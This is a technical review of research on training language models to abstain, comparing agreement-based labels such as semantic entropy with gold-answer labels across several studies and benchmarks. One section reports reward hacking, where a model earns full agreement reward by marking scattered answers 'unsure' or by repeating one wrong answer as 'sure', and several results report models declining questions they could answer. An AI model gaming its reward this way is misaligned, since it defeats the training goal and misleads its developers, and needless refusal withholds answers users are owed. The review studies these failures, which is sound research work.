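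An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, objected to the supervised methods for a different reason. Semantic entropy scores the question as a whole and not the individual answers, so their method, FiSCoRe, rewards each sampled answer separately. The model gives a short answer and then writes "sure" or "unsure", and An and Xu count "unsure" as abstention.

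FiSCoRe uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same question. In each step, the model produces a group of G outputs, here ten, and each output receives a reward r. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If every output in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero.

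To compute the agreement reward, FiSCoRe sorts the group's answers into semantic clusters using bidirectional entailment. An answer marked "sure" earns 1 if its cluster contains at least half the group, and 0 otherwise. An answer marked "unsure" earns 1 if its cluster contains less than half the group, and 0 otherwise. With ten outputs, the cutoff is five. For the Canberra example, whose clusters have 6, 3 and 1 members, the rewards are:

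| Answer | Cluster size | Reward if "sure" | Reward if "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the model marks all ten answers "sure". The six Canberra outputs earn 1 and the other four earn 0, so the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each Canberra output has an advantage of +0.82, and each of the others has −1.22. As intended, training makes "Canberra, sure" more likely and "Sydney, sure" less likely.

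Now suppose the model marks all ten answers "unsure". The advantages become −0.82 for Canberra and +1.22 for Sydney and Melbourne. Because the advantage applies to the whole output, including the answer, training makes the model less likely to write "unsure" after Canberra, but it also makes Canberra less likely and the two wrong answers more likely.

### What happens without the accuracy reward

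FiSCoRe's agreement reward doesn't need gold answers, but the full method does, because An and Xu added an accuracy reward of 1 for any answer that matches the gold answer in meaning. A third reward gives up to 1 for following the required format, and the model can earn the other two only if the format is fully correct. In their training configuration, An and Xu weighted agreement at 1, accuracy at 4 and format at 2.

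With these weights, accuracy counts for more than agreement. If six sampled answers are Canberra, "Canberra, sure" earns 7 points and "Sydney, unsure" earns 3. If instead six are Sydney and three are Canberra, "Sydney, sure" earns 3 and "Canberra, unsure" earns 7. FiSCoRe can therefore teach the model correct answers as well as when to abstain. This matters when comparing its results with those of methods that use only agreement.

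To see how much the accuracy reward mattered, An and Xu varied its weight while holding the agreement weight at 1. In their results for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the model abstained on almost everything when the accuracy weight was zero. It scored high on declining questions it did not know but close to zero on answering questions it did know. Performance improved as the weight rose and was best at weights above 1. An and Xu suggest that accuracy needs the extra weight because a correct answer is harder to produce than a matching statement of confidence.

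They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The agreement reward checks only whether the model's statement of confidence matches the size of the cluster. A model can satisfy it completely without answering a single question correctly:

- It can give scattered answers and mark them all "unsure". No cluster reaches five, so every output earns 1.
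- It can give the same answer every time and mark it "sure". The cluster has ten members, so every output again earns 1, even if the answer is wrong.

In both cases, all ten rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the agreement reward does not change the model. The "unsure" calculation above suggests how a model could reach the first state. As long as one cluster has at least five members, outputs marked "unsure" get a higher reward if they belong to a smaller cluster, so training moves outputs out of the large one.

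The choice of training questions may also have made this outcome more likely. An and Xu removed questions with a semantic entropy below 1, because answers that mostly agree would bias the model towards "sure" and give GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. If they computed this entropy from ten samples in nats, the filter removed every question on which seven or more answers agreed, and would have removed the Canberra example too. On the remaining questions, at least four of the ten answers, and often all ten, would initially have earned the agreement reward by being marked "unsure".

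An and Xu added the accuracy reward to prevent the opposite failure, in which the model repeats one wrong answer and marks it "sure". Researchers have observed this kind of repetition in training that rewards agreement with the majority. In one example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to two unrelated science problems and earned full reward on both because all its samples agreed. Its reasoning for one contained the correct result, 68.4 grams.

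A proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also explains the failure by showing that rewarding the most likely answer drives its probability towards 1, whether or not it is right. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with majority voting on competition mathematics became consistent much faster than one trained on gold answers, but its accuracy did not improve to match. These methods reward agreement directly, so they push the model towards a single answer. FiSCoRe's agreement reward also allows disagreement if the model reports it, so general abstention is also possible.

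The accuracy reward can help with the second failure only if at least one of the ten outputs is correct. If all ten contain the same wrong answer, each gets zero for accuracy, and the agreement reward still favours "sure". The entropy filter keeps many such questions out of the training set at the start, but a model's answers can become unanimous during training.

Gold answers alone do not prevent a model from declining everything either. Che and colleagues studied a reward that gives +1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. They show that training can push the model towards declining even questions it could answer correctly if answering every question loses points on average. By contrast, FiSCoRe's accuracy reward never penalises wrong answers, and it gives credit for a correct answer even when the model marks it "unsure".

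The blog post on semantic entropy also reports trouble with using agreement as the only reward. It describes training a model to state a numerical confidence that matched the agreement among its sampled answers. Without gold answers, the model kept swinging between overconfidence and underconfidence. The post notes that a model can satisfy such a reward by being confident and consistently wrong. This is weak evidence because the experiment used one run per condition, grouped answers by simple string matching, and trained stated confidence instead of abstention.

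In a second experiment, the same author trained on 1,600 questions for two passes. Accuracy was 31.5% with gold answers alone and 43.6% when half the training used agreement instead. The author again ran each setup only once, but the result suggests that agreement may be a useful supplement when gold answers are scarce.

Methods from 2026 continue to combine rewards for abstaining with rewards for correct answers. *SAVOR* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, uses the model's group of sampled answers to decide when to reward "I am not sure", and it also rewards accuracy. *REIN* (2026), a method for reasoning models, rewards abstaining on questions outside the model's estimated knowledge as well as correct final answers.

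## Do agreement labels work as well as gold answers?

Models trained on agreement labels have usually done about as well as models trained on gold-answer labels, though individual experiments have favoured one or the other. Much of the difference between experiments comes from which questions they used for training, how many of those questions had an "abstain" label, and how they measured success. All the comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

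### R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues trained three early open models with both versions of R-Tuning. They used MMLU and ParaRel, a set of short factual questions built from templates. For each dataset, they trained on half the subject areas and tested on both halves.

They measured average precision. They ranked a model's answers from most to least confident and, at each right answer, calculated the share of answers down to that point that were right. Average precision is the mean of these shares. It is 100% if every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and a random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy. In each table cell, the first figure is for gold-answer labels and the second is for agreement labels.

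| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 93.2 / 93.3 | 93.6 / 94.4 | 94.4 / 95.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 69.4 / 72.0 | 74.6 / 76.4 | 77.3 / 80.9 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 25.0 / 24.6 | 59.1 / 64.7 | 68.9 / 66.0 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 24.8 / 25.5 | 68.7 / 67.7 | 77.4 / 72.7 |

Agreement labels did better than gold-answer labels in eight of the twelve cells, including all six on ParaRel. On MMLU, the smallest model scored about 25%, as expected from random guessing among four options, so its two cells are weak evidence. Gold-answer labels did better in three of the other four MMLU cells.

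Both versions trained the model on the gold answers, so the experiment tested only whether disagreement could replace those answers for sorting questions, not whether a developer could do without them entirely.

### Semantic entropy on Llama 3 8B

Tjandra and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2024 by training the model on its own responses under both kinds of label, so the two versions differed only in which questions had "I don't know the answer" as the target. The datasets were TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedical questions), Natural Questions (queries typed into Google) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here without the passages). The model answered in full sentences in one set of experiments and in a few words in the other.

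The table gives their averages for the accuracy-engagement distance (AED). Lower is better, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses the scale. For a model that never abstains, the AED equals its error rate, so 0.380 for the untuned model means about 38% of its answers were wrong.

| Answers and test questions | Semantic entropy | Gold answers (R-Tuning) | String entropy (R-Tuning-U) | Untuned |
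|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Sentences, new dataset | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

Semantic entropy labels did better than gold answers in every row. In the detailed results, gold answers had the lower AED in only three of 36 combinations of training data, test data and answer length. These figures use Llama 3 70B as the entailment judge. With the smaller DeBERTa judge, the first figure for semantic entropy rises to 0.411, worse than for gold answers.

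The paper's headline reduction of up to 30.1% in "hallucination rates" compares semantic entropy with string entropy (0.364 against 0.521). The reduction is about 9% compared with gold answers and about 4% compared with the untuned model. The AED is also not a hallucination rate, because it counts both wrong answers and lost right answers.

The design also gave semantic entropy an advantage, because Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds for it and kept the best. R-Tuning had no threshold to tune, since it labeled every question the model got wrong as an "abstain" example. The results for the same dataset come from the same 500 questions used to select the threshold. Choosing the best threshold cannot explain the whole difference, since string entropy had the same nine thresholds and still came last on full sentences. When the models answered new datasets in sentences, semantic entropy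 also gave the best trade-off between right and wrong answers across its range of thresholds. With short answers, no method was clearly ahead.

R-Tuning's fixed rule probably did the most harm on datasets where the model made the most errors. Before tuning, the model got about 20% of TriviaQA questions wrong when answering in sentences, but 59% of SQuAD questions. Most of the gold-labelled SQuAD examples therefore trained it to abstain, whereas a high semantic entropy threshold could keep more answers. The detailed results fit this explanation: gold answers scored lower than semantic entropy by an average of 0.01 to 0.02 after training on TriviaQA or BioASQ, but by 0.05 to 0.07 after training on Natural Questions or SQuAD.

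Errors in the gold-answer labels are unlikely to be the main problem. A model that declined exactly the questions it would get wrong would have an AED equal to its original error rate divided by √2. For sentence answers on the same dataset, that AED would be 0.27, but the models trained on gold answers averaged 0.399. The labels marked the right training questions to decline, but the models did not learn to recognise such questions reliably in new data.

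### A comparison that favours gold answers

An and Xu got the opposite result in 2025, when they used both methods as baselines for FiSCoRe. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ParaRel alone, then tested them on ParaRel and three other datasets.

Their measures depend on what the model could do before tuning. A "known" question is one that the original model answered correctly, and an "unknown" question is one that it got wrong. After tuning, each question falls into one of these groups:

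- N₁: known, answered correctly
- N₂: known, answered wrongly
- N₃: known, declined
- N₄: unknown, answered wrongly
- N₅: unknown, declined

An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is low if either is low. An and Xu use one for answering and one for abstaining:

F1_ans = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

F1_abs = 2N₅ / (2N₅ + N₃ + N₄)

F1_rel is the harmonic mean of F1_ans and F1_abs. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a model that followed the agreement labels would answer 50 known questions correctly and decline the other 12. It would answer 10 unknown questions wrongly and decline the other 28. Its F1_ans would be 0.82, its F1_abs 0.72 and its F1_rel 0.77. The table shows the F1_rel scores An and Xu found, multiplied by 100. SciQ contains science exam questions.

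| Test dataset | Llama, gold answers | Llama, semantic entropy | Qwen, gold answers | Qwen, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 79.0 | 76.6 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| TriviaQA | 49.5 | 47.7 | 54.4 | 45.4 |
| Natural Questions | 43.5 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 47.2 |
| SciQ | 39.5 | 31.0 | 48.3 | 54.0 |

Gold-answer labels did better than semantic entropy in six of the eight cases, but both methods did badly on the new datasets because the models declined far too many questions. Before tuning, Llama answered 65.3% of the SciQ questions correctly. After tuning, it answered 14.6% correctly with gold-answer labels and 9.2% with semantic entropy. The two tuned models had F1_abs scores of 51.4 and 50.4, slightly below the 51.5 that a model would get by declining every question.

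The F1 scores favor gold-answer labels because they divide questions into known and unknown with the same test that R-Tuning uses to make its labels. The training data may also have increased the over-abstention. An and Xu removed questions with a semantic entropy below 1 before training, and they do not say that they did this only for FiSCoRe. If they also applied this filter to the baselines, it removed many questions that semantic entropy would have labelled "answer".

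ParaRel itself is a difficult dataset for agreement labels. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained models to state a confidence before answering. Some models learned to predict how many of 20 sampled answers matched their default answer, and others how many were correct. The table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones after training on about 560,000 questions from five datasets.

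| Test dataset | AUROC, trained on agreement | AUROC, trained on gold answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Natural Questions | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ParaRel | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Agreement labels were nearly as useful as gold answers on TriviaQA, but much less useful on ParaRel and on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The measured agreement among the samples did little better on those two datasets (0.63 and 0.55), so training was not the cause. ParaRel's templates may give gold answers an advantage, because gold answers can teach a model that it tends to get a certain type of question wrong even when its samples agree.

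This could explain why gold answers did better in An and Xu's experiments, but not why agreement labels did better on ParaRel in 2023. Zhang and colleagues used older models in that work, though, and trained them on the gold answers with both kinds of label.

### Comparing models that answer equally often

A model can make fewer errors simply by answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compare methods at the same coverage, c. They divide the risk into parts:

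risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the example of 100 questions, r₀ is 0.38, c is 0.6 and G_ans is zero, because the answers did not change. The original model would have got 28 of the 40 declined questions wrong, so G_dis is 0.7 and the risk is 0.633 − 0.467 = 0.167.

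They used this formula to compare an untuned model with one that had learned to abstain by reinforcement learning. The trained model's reward came from gold answers: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For the untuned model, they withheld the answers with the highest semantic entropy until both models had the same coverage. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, G_dis averaged 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for the trained model. The trained model still had a lower risk because its answers had improved, with an average G_ans of about 5 percentage points. For choosing which questions to decline, semantic entropy can therefore work about as well as training with gold answers, although no model in this comparison was trained on agreement labels.

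Asaria and colleagues trained models with gold answers and with a label-free signal, and tried to match their coverage. The label-free signal was the log-probability of a single answer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agreement labels. They tuned six models on 700 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a dataset that includes many questions about little-known people and things, and tested them on another 700 questions about different entities. The table gives each model's risk, as judged by a model from another family.

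| Model | Untuned | Gold-answer labels | Log-probability labels | Coverage with log-probability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

For every model, the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped. Asaria and colleagues report that they detected no difference, but this does not prove that the methods are equal. At 8% coverage, Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 test questions, so its risk of 28.6% is uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way, and a large difference could go unnoticed. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because each model had only one run per method.

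The matching was also only approximate, because the models with gold-answer labels had somewhat higher coverage (about 15% to 50%). Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining gap probably favours their method. As the next step, they propose an equivalence test, which would set the largest difference that counts as negligible and check whether the data rule out anything larger.

### An answer key against the model's own vote

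In the most direct and most recent comparison, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models by reinforcement learning and changed only the source of the reward. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only if the model was right more than half the time. In some runs, accepted answers were those that matched an answer key. In others, the model earned the reward for giving the answer that most of its 32 samples had agreed on before training, or for abstaining if they had disagreed.

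These samples came from the untrained model, so the model could not raise its reward by making its answers more uniform or more scattered, as it can with FiSCoRe's agreement reward. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 new test questions. The table shows the test reward, scored against the true answers. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and always abstaining scores 50.

| Model and dataset | Untrained | Answer key | Own vote |
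|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 65.3 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 63.3 | 69.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 50.7 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 80.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 78.8 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 61.1 | 59.8 | 60.9 |

On average, the vote scored only 0.2 points lower than the answer key. The answer key was clearly ahead only for Qwen on TriviaQA. Its score for Qwen on Natural Questions is inflated because it excludes four of the six runs, those in which the model ended up declining every question. Including them would lower that score to about 51.7 and put the vote slightly ahead on average.

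Yue and Vance explain that the answer key helped so little because a reward can only select among answers the model already gives. The key is not available when the model meets a new question, so the model has to rely on its own confidence, which it learns to use with either kind of reward. When they followed each test question through training, they found that the knowledge in the answer key added only 0.4 points over the vote. The figure was 1.2 points for a language-model judge that could see the reference answers.

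As expected, random labelling errors had little effect on new questions. In one experiment, Yue and Vance trained models with a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. The models repeated many of the accepted wrong answers on the training questions, but on new questions the grader accepted their wrong answers no more often than chance.

Grading errors concentrated on one kind of question did carry over to the trained model. The training set contained twelve questions that Llama could answer about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Yue and Vance changed the grader's verdicts on only those twelve answers. The trained model declined 5% of the other former-state capital questions whose answers it had known when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when the grader rejected them all.

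The vote did cause some harm of this kind. After training on PopQA with the answer key, Qwen declined none of the questions about former states' capitals that it had known the answer to, and Llama declined 2%. After training with the vote, Qwen declined 9% and Llama 11%. Average scores can hide such a loss, so a developer who uses agreement labels should also check results for each type of question.

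Researchers have not settled when a majority vote can replace verified answers for reasoning problems, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The paper also treats the pattern of errors as important, and examines whether errors across a batch of training examples push the model in the same direction.

### Do agreement labels generalise better?

In the results from Tjandra and colleagues, semantic entropy labels had no larger an advantage over gold-answer labels on new datasets than on the training dataset. When the model answered in sentences, the advantage was 0.035 on the training dataset and 0.032 on new ones. For short answers, it was 0.041 and 0.035. The advantage should have grown on new datasets if agreement is a property of the model, as Kossen and colleagues argue, because agreement labels should then transfer well.

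An and Xu's results are mixed. Llama's F1_rel fell by 35 points from ParaRel to the average of the three new datasets with gold answers, and by 37 with semantic entropy. Qwen's fell by 36 points with gold answers and 28 with semantic entropy.

The training method mattered more than the labels. An and Xu also trained models by reinforcement learning on the same data as their semantic-entropy baseline. Llama averaged 57 on the new datasets, compared with 40 after supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen averaged 63, compared with 49.

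The choice of training questions also matters. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained Llama 3 8B with gold-answer labels on TriviaQA instead of ParaRel. The model scored 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ, compared with 43.5 and 39.5 when trained on ParaRel. The two experiments differed in other details, but they show that gold-answer labels do not always fail on new datasets.

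In another experiment, An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share whose target was "I don't know". As that share rose, the models gave fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. Two sources of labels that rank questions by difficulty equally well can therefore produce quite different models if one marks more questions "abstain".

An and colleagues also tested whether noise in gold-answer labels was limiting R-Tuning's performance. They sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, this raised F1_rel only slightly, from 75.0 to 76.2 on TriviaQA and from 58.7 to 60.0 on Natural Questions.

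Ni and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on five new datasets of free-form questions and found that gold answers worked better than agreement labels on average, although agreement labels did better on two of the datasets. Training on agreement for all 560,000 questions gave an average AUROC of 0.70, while training on gold answers for only 1,000 questions gave 0.77. A model can learn to predict its own agreement well and still improve little at predicting correctness, because agreement is a much better guide to correctness on some datasets than on others.

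Training on agreement first and gold answers second worked much better than either of these alternatives. When Ni and colleagues trained on agreement and then on 1,000 gold-labelled questions, the average AUROC on the new datasets rose to 0.84, close to the 0.86 they got from gold answers for all 560,000 questions. The combination also transferred better to MMLU's multiple-choice questions than training on gold answers alone, even when both used the full set of gold labels.

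## When does the score mistake wording or ambiguity for ignorance?

An agreement label can make a model appear to be guessing even when it knows the answer and answers correctly in every sample. This can happen when the judge that sorts answers by meaning puts equivalent answers in separate clusters, or when the question has several right answers. The judge can also group different answers together, which hides a real guess.

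### How a clustering error changes a label

A false split puts answers with the same meaning in separate clusters. Suppose ten samples all name Canberra as Australia's capital, but three of them add that it is in the Australian Capital Territory. If all ten share a cluster, the semantic entropy is zero. If the judge gives the three longer answers a cluster of their own, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

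With a threshold of 0.5, the label changes from "answer" to "abstain", and the model learns to say it doesn't know something it got right all ten times. If only one answer were split off, the entropy would rise to just 0.33 and the label would stay "answer".

A false merge puts answers with different meanings in one cluster. Suppose six sampled answers are "kiwano", a spiny African melon, and four are "kiwi". The entropy is 0.67, so the label should be "abstain". If the judge treats the two fruits as the same, the entropy falls to zero and the model learns to give its default answer, whichever fruit that is.

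False splits mainly reduce coverage, and false merges mainly increase risk. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 60 were labeled "answer" and the model was right on 50 of them. If false splits moved one in ten of those 60 questions to "abstain", regardless of whether the model was right, coverage would fall to 54% and over-abstention would rise from 19% to 27%. The model would give five fewer right answers, and its risk would stay at 17%.

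The largest-cluster share tolerates small splits better if the cutoff is one half. In the Canberra example, it falls from 1 to 0.7, which still gives the label "answer".

### Why equivalent answers end up apart

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three pairs of answers that DeBERTa-large did not accept as equivalent:

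- **Extra correct detail.** Both answers describe mammals as warm-blooded animals with hair, but one adds humans and dogs as examples.
- **A different level of precision.** In one answer mitochondria produce energy for "the cells", and in the other they provide it to "cells in the body".
- **Order of information.** In one answer heated ice boils after becoming water, and in the other it melts into water before boiling.

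These splits come partly from the judge's errors and partly from the bidirectional entailment rule, which is stricter than the question requires. When one answer adds detail, as in the pie-man example, it entails the other but not vice versa, so even a perfect judge would keep them apart. The same applies to the BSkyB example, where one sample gave the full launch date and another only the year.

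Instructions to a language-model judge can relax the test for some differences between answers. In one worked example that Tjandra and colleagues gave their judge, "Anne Boleyn is the wife of Henry VIII" entails "Anne Boleyn is the answer" when the question asks which wife. A developer could go further and merge two answers whenever either entails the other. This would group the BSkyB answers together, but would also merge an answer naming one item with an answer naming four.

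A looser test also makes the clusters depend on the order of the samples. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a rule for comparing dates that ignores a missing month or day. Under this rule, "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, but the two full dates do not match each other. Suppose the model gives each of these three answers once. If "2000" comes first, the greedy procedure compares the other two with it and puts all three in one cluster, with an entropy of zero. If either full date comes first, the procedure forms a cluster of two and a cluster of one, with an entropy of 0.64. The same three answers can therefore fall on either side of a threshold of 0.5. Under strict entailment, the order matters only when the judge's verdicts are inconsistent.

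Some researchers remove the dependence on order by linking every pair of answers that entail each other and merging all answers connected by a chain of links. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false answers to questions about images, does this. One wrong link can then join two whole clusters. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, the judge must keep 25 pairs apart. With an independent 1% chance of error on each pair, the two clusters would merge 22% of the time, and each merger would reduce the entropy from 0.69 to zero. In the greedy procedure, a single error would usually misplace only one answer. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures the variety of claims in model output, also lets a claim join a cluster if it matches any member, and then needs a further step to break up large clusters.

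### How often judges are wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked their DeBERTa judge against 300 hand-labelled generations. It was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% of the time on questions about a passage. Errors are more likely over a whole question than in a single comparison, because ten equivalent answers need nine correct comparisons to end up in one cluster. If each comparison were right 92.7% of the time, independently of the others, all nine would be right for only about half of such questions. The true figure is probably higher, because many short answers are word-for-word repeats that a judge can hardly get wrong.

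In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared several clustering methods with a human annotator's groupings. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 131 questions 100 times each. For every pair of answers to a question, they checked whether the method and the annotator agreed on whether the two belonged in the same group. Some of the methods use embeddings, which represent each answer as a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The table covers questions on which the annotator found more than one meaning.

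| Clustering method | Pairs grouped as the annotator did |
|---|---|
| Entailment, DeBERTa-v3 | 85% |
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 84% |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 82% |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 79% |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 66% |
| Embeddings, no fixed radius | 69% |

Even the best methods disagreed with the annotator on about one pair of answers in seven. This test is harsher than Kuhn and colleagues' test, because one misplaced answer counts as an error in many pairs. The questions were also unusual in that they all had several right answers.

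Chejarla looked for false merges. A small DeBERTa-v3 model judged eight open models' answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and merged 9,812 pairs. In a random sample of 200 of these, one rater found 175 merges acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 joined two different short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi" or "bagpuss" and "casper". With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. The audit covered only merged pairs, so it does not measure false splits.

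### How much the errors matter for training

Whether abstention tuning helps can depend on the choice of judge. When the model answered in sentences, tuning on the labels that Tjandra and colleagues made with DeBERTa left it worse than no tuning, while tuning on those made with Llama 3 70B improved it. The table gives the accuracy-engagement distance for each judge (lower is better).

| Answers and test questions | Llama 3 70B judge | DeBERTa judge |
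|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.364 | 0.411 |
| Sentences, new dataset | 0.406 | 0.432 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.428 | 0.427 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.473 | 0.482 |

The judge mattered much less for short answers. Tjandra and colleagues suggest that short answers vary less in wording, so a weak judge has fewer chances to make mistakes. They chose the best of nine thresholds separately for each judge. If DeBERTa had raised the entropy of every question by a similar amount, a higher threshold should have corrected for this, so its errors probably varied from one question to the next.

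An earlier experiment by Tian and colleagues also suggests that erratic errors do more harm than steady ones. They trained models to write more accurate biographies and medical answers, not to abstain. To measure confidence in a claim, they repeatedly sampled answers to a question about it and grouped those answers either with GPT-3.5 or by string matching, the word comparison described earlier. They then trained the model to prefer, in each pair of texts, the one whose claims had the higher average confidence. The table shows the percentage of correct facts in the trained models' texts.

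| Task and confidence score | String matching | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, largest-cluster share | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| Biographies, entropy | 81.0% | 77.8% |
| Medical answers, largest-cluster share | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| Medical answers, entropy | 71.1% | 66.1% |

String matching did better in all four comparisons, although one difference is tiny and the test sets covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions. Tian and colleagues suspect that string matching misjudges entropy in a consistent direction, while GPT-3.5 sometimes overestimates it and sometimes underestimates it. If two texts should have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, lowering both by 0.1 keeps them in the right order, but lowering the first and raising the second by 0.1 reverses the order, and the model trains on the wrong preference. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They also say string matching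 underestimates entropy, although counting paraphrases as different answers should raise it, but their explanation works whichever direction the bias runs.

Chejarla found a similar pattern when detecting errors in short answers. On the two trivia datasets, replacing exact matching (ignoring punctuation, articles and capitalization) with entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. With five samples, semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.808. False merges may be the reason, but Chejarla did not test how they affected each method. A larger judge might have done better.

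These results do not justify string matching for longer answers. Its bias grows with the number of ways to phrase an answer, so the bias is steady only when answers are short and similar in form. String entropy, which has the same bias, gave Tjandra and colleagues their worst results on full sentences.

Clustering errors are also probably more common on questions about dates, lists and explanations, where answers vary in precision and detail. Yue and Vance found that random grading errors had little effect on new questions, but errors concentrated on one type of question carried over to them. A model tuned on labels with many false splits on date questions could therefore learn to decline such questions even when it can answer them. A developer could check for these errors before training by reading the clusters for a sample of questions of each type.

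### Better judges, embeddings and graded similarity

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, but it takes more computing. Ten answers need up to 45 comparisons with two entailment checks each, so 2,000 training questions could require up to 180,000 checks by a model with 70 billion parameters. The actual number is lower because most answers join an existing cluster early. Chejarla used a small judge because a larger one was too slow for about 297,000 pairs of answers. A larger judge also does not always help. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human annotator no more often than the much smaller DeBERTa-v3, and McCabe and colleagues chose the smaller model for their main experiments to save money.

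Sampling short answers would also reduce the judge's errors without extra work. However, the untuned Llama 3 8B made more mistakes with short answers than with sentences (47% against 38%), so labels from short answers may not match what the model can do when it answers in sentences.

Embeddings need only one calculation per answer instead of one or two per pair, but they measure similarity rather than whether two answers mean the same thing. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" may have close embeddings because they share a topic and most of their words. The results also depend heavily on how close two answers must be to count as equivalent, as the fall from 82% to 66% in the table of clustering methods shows. *HEDGE* sets this distance automatically by maximising AUROC, but calculating AUROC requires knowing which answers are correct. A developer who did the same would need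 gold answers, which the labelling method is supposed to do without.

Grewal and colleagues avoid the cutoff between clusters by not forming clusters. Their score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of answers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The three pairs that DeBERTa rejected had similarities of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.89, so they would add little to the uncertainty score. Grewal and colleagues tested the score on Natural Questions with five samples per question, setting each method's threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

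| Model | Right answers accepted: semantic entropy / embeddings | Wrong answers accepted: semantic entropy / embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% / 78% | 17% / 26% |
| Phi 3.5 | 67% / 76% | 17% / 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% / 74% | 23% / 33% |

As training labels, the embedding scores would produce fewer needless "I don't know" targets but would also keep more wrong answers. For all three models, the gain in right answers is larger than the increase in wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the model's answers are wrong to begin with and how much harm a wrong answer does.

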